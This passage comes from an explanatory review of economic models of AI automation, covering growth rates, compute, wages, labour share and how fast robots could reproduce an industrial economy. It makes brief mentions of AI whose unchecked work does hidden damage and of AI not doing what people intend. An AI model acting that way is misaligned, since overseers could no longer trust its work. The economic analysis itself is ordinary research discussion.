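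In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that innovation in the model is undirected, because one stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, companies have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that hold back production, because those tasks become expensive.

This objection is right about the model but weaker than it seems. Companies had the same incentive throughout the period in the data, when labour received more than half of all income, yet ChatGPT's estimates show a roughly steady automation rate that has slowed slightly since 2000. That rate already includes the effect of any research directed in response to the incentive. The future will differ only if AI makes the remaining tasks easier to automate than similar effort did in the past.

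Coey also proposes adding a stock of digital workers, which investors could expand much faster than the human workforce. But the model's machines can already replace people completely at any task where they are good enough, and investors can build more of them. So a separate stock would change the results only if digital workers were good at the tasks that ordinary machines do badly. They might well be, since, unlike a combine harvester, one AI system can learn many kinds of work.

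Two more of Coey's suggestions concern the numbers in the model that come from historical data. AI may make research more productive, which would strengthen the feedback in ways that can't be seen in 70 years of data. People may also use AI within the remaining human tasks. A teacher with a good AI assistant might improve by far more than 0.5 percent a year. If human tasks improved by 3 percent a year, even an economy with permanent human work would keep growing faster than the United States has.

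The blogger Bayesian Investor attributes the whole disagreement to how general AI is. On this view, AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning from one task began to carry over to others, and Jones and Tonetti's sources, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to show the effect. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

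The lack of recent data is a real weakness because the automation rate matters so much. But the prediction for robots depends largely on whether a trend that researchers measured on cognitive tasks also holds for physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. Neither side can use data on office work to show how quickly machines will learn these jobs.

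Explosive growth does not require machines to do every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a new model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration also produces explosive growth when the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

#### Which human tasks would matter

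The economy in Jones and Tonetti's model produces a single good, which people consume, invest or spend on research. A task that is essential for one use is therefore essential for all three. If only people can run a kindergarten class, a shortage of teachers also limits the supply of robots.

That is a strong assumption. Bayesian Investor argues that patient care or sport might stay with people without slowing industrial expansion, because building factories doesn't require either. One task in twenty could then remain human while the industries that make machines grow as though automation were complete. People would still run short of care and teaching, and how much this held back their incomes would depend on how much of their spending went to those services. Whether making more machines requires any human tasks would matter more than the share of human tasks in the whole economy. Physical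 constraints such as energy would be more likely to limit this kind of growth.

#### Checking the machines

Human verification could be the last weak link even if AI can do all other work. People may want a human to check an AI's building design or diagnosis before relying on it, and the law may require someone to take responsibility. Unlike kindergarten teaching, checking could be essential in every industry, including those that make machines.

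Suppose checking takes 5 percent of working time, and every unit of output needs a fixed amount of checking. If everyone became a checker, output could rise 20-fold. After that, it could grow only if there were more checkers or each one could check more. If the amount each person could check doubled every ten years, output per person would still grow by about 7 percent a year.

So how much this weak link limits growth depends on whether checking stays slow. Inspectors can examine samples instead of every item, and machines can do much of the inspection, as the second AI agent did in the freelance tests described earlier. Firms will also skip human checks where mistakes are cheap to correct. Human checks are likely to last longest where errors are dangerous or hard to notice, which is also where a machine's approval is least convincing.

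### What economists expect

Jones's own published view lies between the two simulations. In the journal article *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, over a period of decades. (Jones went on leave to work for Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the article.)

Moll and Imas (2026) reach similar numbers in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, even though they say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. That is about twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation and less than half the rate in their fast one.

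Forecasts from people in the AI industry are much higher. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as forecasting growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as forecasting 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to prepare for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

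These are the published opinions of people who chose to make a forecast, so they are a better guide to the range of the debate than to what a typical economist believes. The groups also seem to disagree about more than AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two sides stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different assumptions about the world.

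Jones and Tonetti's work implies that someone who thinks AI will continue the automation of the past 70 years should expect 2 to 3 percent growth for decades, while someone who expects every industry to change as computing did should expect something near 10 percent by the 2040s. Even on the slow path, it would start to matter in 2080 or 2100 whether any tasks still need people, but Moll and Imas make no claim about those years.

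## Restrepo: an economy that grows with its computing power

In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, it takes most of a century before growth depends on whether machines can do the very hardest tasks. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that they can, and works out where the economy ends up. Output eventually grows as fast as computing power, and wages settle at or below the cost of the compute that would replace a worker. How fast computing power itself grows is an assumption of the model, so it gives no forecast of the growth rate. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

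### Two premises

This is another task model. The amount of each task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. Output depends on the amounts of all the tasks and doubles if they all double, a property called constant returns to scale. Restrepo does not choose a particular formula or a value of σ, so the results hold for many different economies.

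The first premise is that α eventually becomes finite for every task. Restrepo calls this AGI, a broader use of the term than Davidson's because it includes physical and social work. The second premise is that the total amount of compute grows without limit. Even if both premises hold, firms may leave a task to people if matching a person at it takes an enormous amount of compute that they could use elsewhere.

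### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Possible bottlenecks include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. Possible supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

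Bottlenecks are a wider category than Jones and Tonetti's weak links, which require a σ below 1. By the paper's definition, every task in the standard task function is a bottleneck, whatever the value of σ, unless tasks are perfect substitutes. For example, if σ is 2 and output grows a millionfold while the amount of one task stays fixed, the value of one more unit of that task rises a thousandfold, and it keeps rising as output grows. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode by Benzell and Fradkin about the paper, Benzell suggests that tasks with a σ above 1 would count as supplementary, but the definition does not support this. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would ever pay for more of it, as there might be for live music.

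### Why output becomes proportional to compute

Once machines can do every task with a finite amount of compute, growth in compute is enough to make output grow without limit. Even if a planner spread the compute evenly over all the tasks, each doubling of compute would double the machines' output.

Suppose that only people do some bottleneck task. The number of people is fixed, which limits how much of the task can be done, so the value of each additional unit rises without limit. Eventually, one more unit is worth more than the compute needed to produce it, and firms start using machines. The same argument applies to every bottleneck task, so machines end up doing all of them, sometimes alongside people. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to automate.

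Trade theory allows for this outcome, although it seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade if each specialises in what it does relatively well. A country that is large enough makes both goods. In the example from Restrepo's conference slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, AI makes bread and people make wine. As compute grew, bread would become ever more plentiful while the supply of wine stayed the same, so it would be worth using some of the compute for wine.

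When machines do some of every task, compute also determines what human work is worth. Someone who does a task that would otherwise take a certain amount of compute frees exactly that amount for other uses. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output is therefore

Y = A × (Q + C × L)

where Q is now the world's total compute, L is the number of workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. C is the compute needed to replace one worker at the most compute-intensive task that the worker can do. People are best employed at that task because it saves the most compute.

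The plus sign matters because it means that, after full automation, people add to output as extra chips would. Before then, more machines make workers more valuable, because production needs both.

One more worker adds A × C to output, so a competitive employer would pay a wage of A × C. Workers in supplementary jobs that machines never take over earn less than this, since firms would otherwise automate the jobs. Firms keep employing people in these jobs because so many people can do them that wages are low. The jobs can offer stable employment, but their wages cannot keep rising with output.

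Restrepo mentions the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary and that nobody will ever bother to automate it. Fortune (2026) turned this into a claim that most human work won't be automated, but the model doesn't establish how much of today's work is supplementary.

Wages also stagnate in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are complements, the economy shifts towards work that has little data, including the work people do. The shift helps wages at first, but it also produces the data AI needs to learn that work.

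### An example with the paper's figures

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, the computers matched between a thousand and a million brains, far fewer than the billions of people in the workforce.

The stock of compute has since grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. One H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the total is about 4 × 10²² per second, or 40 times the figure in Restrepo's paper.

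Suppose the world has 4 billion workers who earn $50 trillion a year in total, and replacing each one takes 10¹⁶ operations per second. The table applies the formula to increasingly large stocks of compute. The last two columns show how long it would take to reach each stock from the 2025 level at two growth rates. In the first, compute triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. In the second, it grows about 29 percent a year, which matches the thousandfold rise that Restrepo reports for 1980 to 2007.

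| World compute, operations per second | Output per year | Labour's share | Years if compute triples annually | Years at the 1980–2007 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | $100 trillion | 50% | 6 | 27 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | $5,050 trillion | 1% | 10 | 45 |
| 4 × 10²⁹ | $500,000 trillion | 0.01% | 15 | 63 |

The average wage is $12,500 in every row, so labour's share collapses only because output grows. If replacing a worker took 10¹⁸ operations per second instead, each row would need a hundred times as much compute, which would add about 4 years at the fast rate and 18 at the slow one.

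Output grows more slowly than compute at first because people still account for much of it. It grows half as fast as compute in the first row and almost as fast in the second.

Restrepo also cites a long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴ operations per second, but the result does not depend on a number that large. At GATE's waste-heat limit of about 6 × 10³⁰, labour's share would already be below a thousandth of a percent.

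The brain figures are a weaker part of the example because, as in GATE, they leave out the robots that physical work requires. Restrepo deals with this by treating Q as a bundle of computing and energy where necessary, and Benzell thinks "robots" would be a more useful name for it. If robots multiply more slowly than chips, labour's share will fall more slowly than in the table.

### When wages end up higher or lower

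Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone where they produced everything as people did before AGI. Their output there would equal their former wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their former wages.

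That "before" is an economy with no compute, whose wages are a much lower benchmark than today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write in *Discussion*, their published response to the paper, that it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation.

A small example shows how workers could lose. An economy has 100 workers and two equally important tasks, with a σ of 1. Without machines, output is 100 and each worker earns 1. Machines then become able to do the first task, and do as much of it as 900 people could. All the workers move to the second task, output rises to 600, and each worker earns 3. When the machines can do the second task too, output rises to 1,000, but the wage falls by two thirds, back to 1, which is still consistent with Restrepo's guarantee.

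Wages fall in the same way in Korinek and Suh's model. Their result seems to conflict with Restrepo's only because they compare the final wage with a different starting point.

Workers earn more in the long run if machines need much more compute for some tasks than for others. If matching a person at the second task took a hundred times as much compute as at the first, people would specialise in the second task and their final wage would be 10 instead of 1. Better algorithms that halved the compute needed for both tasks would leave that wage unchanged, because each worker would replace half as much compute but each unit of compute would be worth twice as much. If the compute needed for only the second task fell to a quarter, the wage would fall from 10 to 5. Long-run wages therefore depend on how much more compute machines will still need for the tasks people specialise in than for other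 tasks, which nobody knows yet.

If firms know how to automate a task before they have enough compute, they automate it gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as they can. Workers' pay then drops suddenly when firms automate the last task that only those workers could do, as in the two-task example.

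The guarantee can fail altogether if production also needs something scarce, such as land or minerals, because the workers in the separate zone would compete with the AI economy for it. Benzell compares them to someone who plans to live off the forest and finds that AI has already taken the wood. Investors might also stop building the equipment that makes people productive if equipment for AI is more profitable.

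Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But workers who own none of these inputs would receive only the wages, which could fall even as the total rises. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. The model rules this out by assuming competitive markets.

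Benzell and Fradkin find it hard to apply results about an infinite future to the next hundred years. Benzell sees about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI, and Fradkin an 80 percent chance. Both expect labour to keep more than 1 percent of income over that period, although Benzell is more than 90 percent confident that its share will fall very far, perhaps to 5–20 percent.

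### Adding science

In an extension, part of the compute does research, which makes all production more efficient. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances, and the number β measures how quickly. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the rate of progress that the same research effort can achieve. Output then grows at

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by 10 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year with β at 1 and by about 13 percent with β at 3. In older growth models of this type, lasting progress requires a growing population, because only people can do research. Here, growth can continue while the population shrinks.

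The extension also changes the outlook for wages, though Restrepo does not emphasise this. Better technology makes both workers and machines more productive, so the equations imply that wages grow at g_Q/β. If compute grows by 10 percent a year, wages grow by 10 percent a year when β is 1 and by 3.3 percent when β is 3. Labour's share of income still tends to zero because compute keeps accumulating, but wages stop growing only if technology stops improving.

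Restrepo also derives how much compute society should devote to science. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and β is 3, the best long-run share is about 22 percent. This assumes that people discount the future by 2 percent a year and value every percentage increase in consumption equally. An economy that starts with less knowledge than its research resources could sustain should devote a larger share to science at first.

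Restrepo concludes that automating science need not make growth explode, because explosive growth would require an explosion in compute. This conclusion follows from the model's assumption that the growth of compute is fixed in advance. Researchers in the model improve production in general, but their discoveries don't make chips cheaper or easier to build.

### Can compute replace every kind of work?

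Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, since people watch sport partly for the human struggle. Restrepo expects enough compute to make up for any missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it wasn't human. The example is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport, where human effort is much of what spectators pay for.

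However, Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow without limit even if only people can do some tasks, as long as the value of those tasks has a ceiling and machines can do enough of the others. In other words, the tasks that compute cannot replace must all be supplementary. Restrepo thinks cultural work is probably supplementary, because it competes with AI-generated entertainment. Even if everyone came to regard some human art form as infinitely valuable, it would sustain growing wages for only a few people.

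A bottleneck task that only people could do would be a much bigger problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes human verification as such a task, arguing that unchecked AI work can look useful while doing hidden damage to the capital stock. Restrepo rules this out with the first premise, that machines can do every task, including verification.

Thompson and colleagues point out that scarce minerals could undermine the assumption of constant returns to scale. The model's output formula also includes how much people value what the economy makes, and people may not value twice as many goods twice as much.

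### What determines the growth of compute

The stock of compute grows because people spend more on chips and because each dollar buys a better chip. Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips will keep improving. Improvement in ordinary processors slowed from 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 to 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Epoch AI estimates that the computation per dollar of these chips has historically grown by about 30 percent a year.

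Rising spending has recently accounted for more of the growth in computing power. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. According to Epoch AI, world spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. If this spending grew by 70 percent a year, it would equal today's entire world output in about nine years. Growth in computing power may already have slowed. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

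If spending levelled off while chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, compute would eventually grow by about 30 percent a year, and so would output in the model without science. If chips also stopped improving, purchases would eventually only replace worn-out chips, and growth would stop. Restrepo's results are compatible with a world economy that grows by 3 percent a year or by 200 percent, depending on the path assumed for compute.

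The path of compute is not really independent of output. Epoch AI estimates that if the leading developers used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if total spending more than doubled annually. Spending could grow that fast only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Long-run output therefore depends on compute, which itself depends on how much output people invest in it. Adding that investment decision would turn the model into an AK economy, where, as Benzell stresses, growth depends on the reinvestment rate. Thompson and colleagues also urge economists to include the production of compute in future models.

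### How long the approach could take

The years in the table are based on the assumption that firms automate tasks as soon as there is enough compute. Thompson and colleagues expect a slower transition, because AI still costs far more than people for many tasks. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving cuts the cost by a factor of a million, so this can be true only of tasks where automation started out extremely expensive, such as a custom system that would save one small business a few minutes a day. General-purpose AI avoids much of the cost of building a separate system for each task.

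Better algorithms could also shorten the wait. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, more efficient algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. They used low scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, to argue that some tasks may need vastly more compute, but those scores date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

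A slow fall in costs could prevent the outcome, not just delay it. If AI remains too expensive for many tasks, investors may stop expanding the stock of compute because there is too little profitable work for it. Thompson and colleagues point out that the economy could then settle at a limited amount of compute, with people still doing work that machines could in principle do. The second premise would then fail, and the predicted growth rate and vanishing labour share would no longer follow.

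## Binder: how fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, and the AK formula needs a value for A, the yearly output of one unit of machinery. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses official data instead of a list of tasks to estimate how quickly machines, factories and robots could build more of themselves. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even with the production methods of 2017.

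### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much steel carmakers, builders and toolmakers each use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables.

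Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. Together, the tables show what expanding production would require. To make more cars every year, an economy needs more steel each year and more car factories, which take concrete, steel and machinery to build. The entries are in dollars, but a dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed amount of steel, so the tables still describe physical requirements fairly closely.

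### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an economy has only two industries:

- Making one machine a year requires a stock of 1 machine and 0.5 units of material.
- Producing one unit of material a year requires a stock of 0.5 machines.

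If this economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 80 of them making machines and 20 producing material. The 80 machines make 80 new ones a year and use up 40 units of material, which is exactly what the other 20 produce. The economy therefore needs 1.25 machines in total for each machine it makes per year. If 10 percent of the machines wear out annually, the growth rate is

g = 1/1.25 − 0.10 = 0.70

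or 70 percent a year. New machines immediately start helping to make more machines, so growth compounds continuously, and the stock doubles in about a year. (Binder's growth rates compound in the same way.)

The fastest rate requires the right mix of industries. If 50 of the 100 machines could only produce material, the other 50 could make at most 50 new machines a year, and growth would start at 40 percent. Installation delays also slow growth. If every new machine took six months to install, growth would settle at 52 percent and doubling would take 16 months.

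For an economy with hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

x = Mx + Dx + gCx

where x lists the output of every industry. M contains the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and C the capital it must own. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which all the industries can grow together with nothing left over for people to consume.

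### The calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which begins a more technical series, Binder applies this equation to 398 US industries. The calculation replaces human workers with robots and computers but keeps all other production methods as they were in 2017.

Most factories stand idle for part of the week, so the result depends on how intensively companies use their equipment. Binder considers four levels of use. The lowest is what companies reported in Census Bureau surveys. At the second, every machine runs throughout existing shifts. At the third, the emergency level, plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and cooling. The highest is a theoretical maximum at which equipment runs every hour of the week. The table shows how many months output takes to double, and each row adds something to the row above.

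| What the calculation includes | Current use | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two columns, so its output would double every 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. A similar calculation for other rich countries gives comparable results.

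Robots and computers slow growth only a little because they are cheap compared with the rest of the capital. The central case assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to mass-produce. If it works almost continuously at tasks that would pay a person $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Controlling robots and doing office work also take computing power. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, which requires roughly $3,300 of data-centre capital per worker replaced.

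These are optimistic figures for technology that does not yet exist. Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, such an increase lengthens the doubling time at emergency use from 11 to 18 months. A tenfold increase may also be too small to cover the uncertainty about computing, because the plausible range for how much computing a human-level worker needs spans a factor of 10,000.

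Construction lags have a larger effect. Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings before new capital becomes useful. The average lag is only about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before a factory opens, so six months is realistic for a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With lags of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, and mining costs at their original level, doubling would take 18 months instead of 11.

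In the calculation, machinery makes up 17 percent of the economy's output, up from 1 percent today, and construction makes up 20 percent, up from 5. Leontief's accurate steel forecast is only modest evidence that the tables would still work after such a change, because it covered five years in which the American economy changed far less.

### How much people consume

The last row of the table assumes that a planner weighs current against future consumption, using the same kind of formula as GATE. The results match a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1.5. With GATE's defaults of 5 percent and 1.45, output would double in about 22 months at emergency use, instead of 26.

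Binder also gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, as does the flow of goods and services to its people. This seems to leave out lags and rising resource costs, because 20 months is about twice the 11-month doubling time before either is included. Starting from the 14-month figure instead, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

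At emergency use, and allowing for lags and costlier resources, the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year, doubling in less than 32 months, if its owners reinvested at least 44 percent of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Today, Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder explains that building many more factories now would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them.

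### Starting from today's economy

If AGI arrived tomorrow, the economy would have too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories to grow at its maximum rate. Binder models the transition with a less detailed table of 71 industries. In the model, electricity generation, which is already large and requires a lot of capital, doubles in about four years (19 percent growth a year) and again in another two (41 percent a year). Meanwhile, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions.

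Early in an industrial explosion, physical goods would probably become more expensive as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Factories might also employ more manual workers while the boom lasted, though the later stages could look quite different.

The yearly doubling is an upper limit on how fast physical output could grow with 2017 production methods. It is not a forecast of actual output growth, which depends on how people invest and when robots become capable enough, or of GDP, which depends on prices that automation would change greatly. New technology could raise the limit, and Binder expects even existing methods to become more productive once companies no longer have to design them around human workers. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that these analyses show an industrial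 explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

### From cognitive work to robots

The calculation assumes that machines can do all the physical work of mining, building and manufacturing. Cognitive automation alone would not achieve that. Binder argues that it would soon lead to physical automation, because an AI that can do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and controlling things in real time. Such an AI could operate machinery if given access to it.

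Crude hardware can evidently do skilled work when a capable mind controls it, which supports part of this argument. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. They later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

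It is less clear that skill at a computer includes the control that physical work needs. An engineer can design a gearbox without being able to assemble one, and few remote jobs require reacting to touch, such as feeling a bolt slip. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to automate physical tasks later than cognitive ones, partly because data on physical work are expensive to collect. Bricklayers don't leave behind documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, as office workers do.

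Robotics has made progress on some of these problems. In August 2026, Binder reported that AI systems trained on recordings of people operating robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could also direct robot arms and fly drones. These results suggest that the methods behind language models transfer to handling objects, but they do not show that robots could run a mine for months, repairing one another when something breaks.

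Sales figures are no better as a guide. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. But as of April 2026, most humanoids could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was 570,000 a year but doubled only about every eight years.

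Even if humanoids suddenly became useful, manufacturers would need time to build them. Denain and Rivière identify precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, as the main shortage. Current world output could support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

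Ten million robots working around the clock would replace about 44 million full-time workers, or roughly 1 percent of the world's workforce. That might still be enough to start an automated industrial sector, since the first robots could work in the factories that make more robots. Denain and Rivière leave out this feedback and assume that people manage the expansion, so their estimates describe the start of the process better than its later speed. The reducers also show a weakness of input-output tables, which use industry-wide averages that can hide a shortage of one component.

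Some physical tasks might take much longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes two ways this could keep people at work. If computing power stays limited, some tasks need only be very expensive to automate. If it grows without limit, human labour is sure to last only if machines can never do some essential physical task. Binder replies that even if one task in twenty needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, as in the earlier example of human checking.

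### Other estimates of the same speed

Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to speed up even before robots replace manual workers. In their first stage, AI directs people's physical work, for example by watching through a worker's phone and giving advice. They guess that better work by individuals would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and former office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, which they round to a tenfold increase. This seems high unless investors also build many more machines, because Binder calculates that running American equipment every hour of the week would only roughly double what it can produce.

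For the next stage, in which robots build more robots, Davidson and Hadshar use two simple methods:

| Method | Starting figure | Main adjustments | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare what factories produce with what they cost | US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, which implies about 2 years | AI management makes factories more productive | About 1 year or less |
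| Ask how soon a robot pays for itself | A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year takes 5 months | New factories are costly and slow to build, but AI replaces the office work behind each robot | About 1 year or less |

They have more confidence in the first method. Elsewhere in the research note, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", which shows how rough the estimates are.

The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use the same basic idea: Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the factory method. Binder's calculation is more thorough because it includes the mines, power stations and builders that factories rely on.

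In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) started instead from the cost of an AI worker. If its chips and energy cost $15,000, their model gives growth above 30 percent a year whenever people reinvest at least 20 percent of output. If matching a brain took ten times as much computation, the cost would be $150,000 and people would have to reinvest all output to reach that growth rate. Their estimate leaves out robots and nearly all wear and tear, but hardware prices have fallen since they made it.

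Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They suggest that doubling could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days. But an industrial economy also has to build power stations and chip factories, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast it could double.

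### Why physical capital becomes the bottleneck

The economist Jakub Growiec and colleagues have developed a theory that explains why the growth of machinery would matter so much. It divides production into hardware (human muscles and machines), which performs physical actions, and software (human thinking and AI), which determines what those actions are. Each needs the other, since a plan can't move bricks by itself and an excavator needs a person or an AI to steer it.

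Human thinking limits output until full automation, when AI can do all of that thinking. Developers can then copy the software onto as much hardware as exists, so software stops being scarce. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), long-run growth after full automation is therefore proportional to the growth of computers and robots.

Davidson's simulation has the same bottleneck. Unlimited AGIs raise output only four- to sixfold until the stock of buildings and machines grows. Binder calculates an upper limit on how fast industry could add to that stock.

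*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that the share of income going to physical capital, including computers and robots, rises towards 100 percent. The share going to AI software may rise sharply at first, but both it and the share going to human thinking eventually fall towards zero. The paper adds that a shortage of robots might temporarily benefit manual workers, much as in Binder's account of the early boom.

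Growiec and colleagues leave saving and markets unspecified, so their model does not give a growth rate. The bottleneck follows from their assumption that hardware and software cannot easily replace each other. This assumption is plausible for construction and manufacturing, but less obvious for software development or entertainment, where better AI might add a lot of value on the same computers.

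Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in a more recent version of their review. Automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Energy, minerals and land

Several years before Binder's calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine reasons why highly capable AI might not lead to growth above 30 percent a year.

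| Objection | Their judgement of whether it would prevent explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely |
| People cannot make AI do what they intend | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too difficult | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
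| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely |
| Output reaches fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

They nevertheless put the chance of explosive growth this century, given AGI, at about even, because several obstacles that are each unlikely can together pose a substantial risk of preventing it. They were also wary of applying growth models to conditions no economist has observed.

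To assess scarce inputs, they first estimated how often such bottlenecks appear. Economic growth has accelerated about 30-fold since early agriculture, and one major bottleneck has emerged along the way, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another will emerge before growth accelerates tenfold again. They lowered this estimate after looking at specific resources, but a single past case is a weak basis for any percentage.

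Binder's model can test how much some resources would limit growth. Metals have a small effect. Miners would have to dig up poorer ores, which might double or triple the equipment needed per tonne of copper or nickel. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, more expensive metals would reduce the growth rate from 79 percent a year to about 77 percent.

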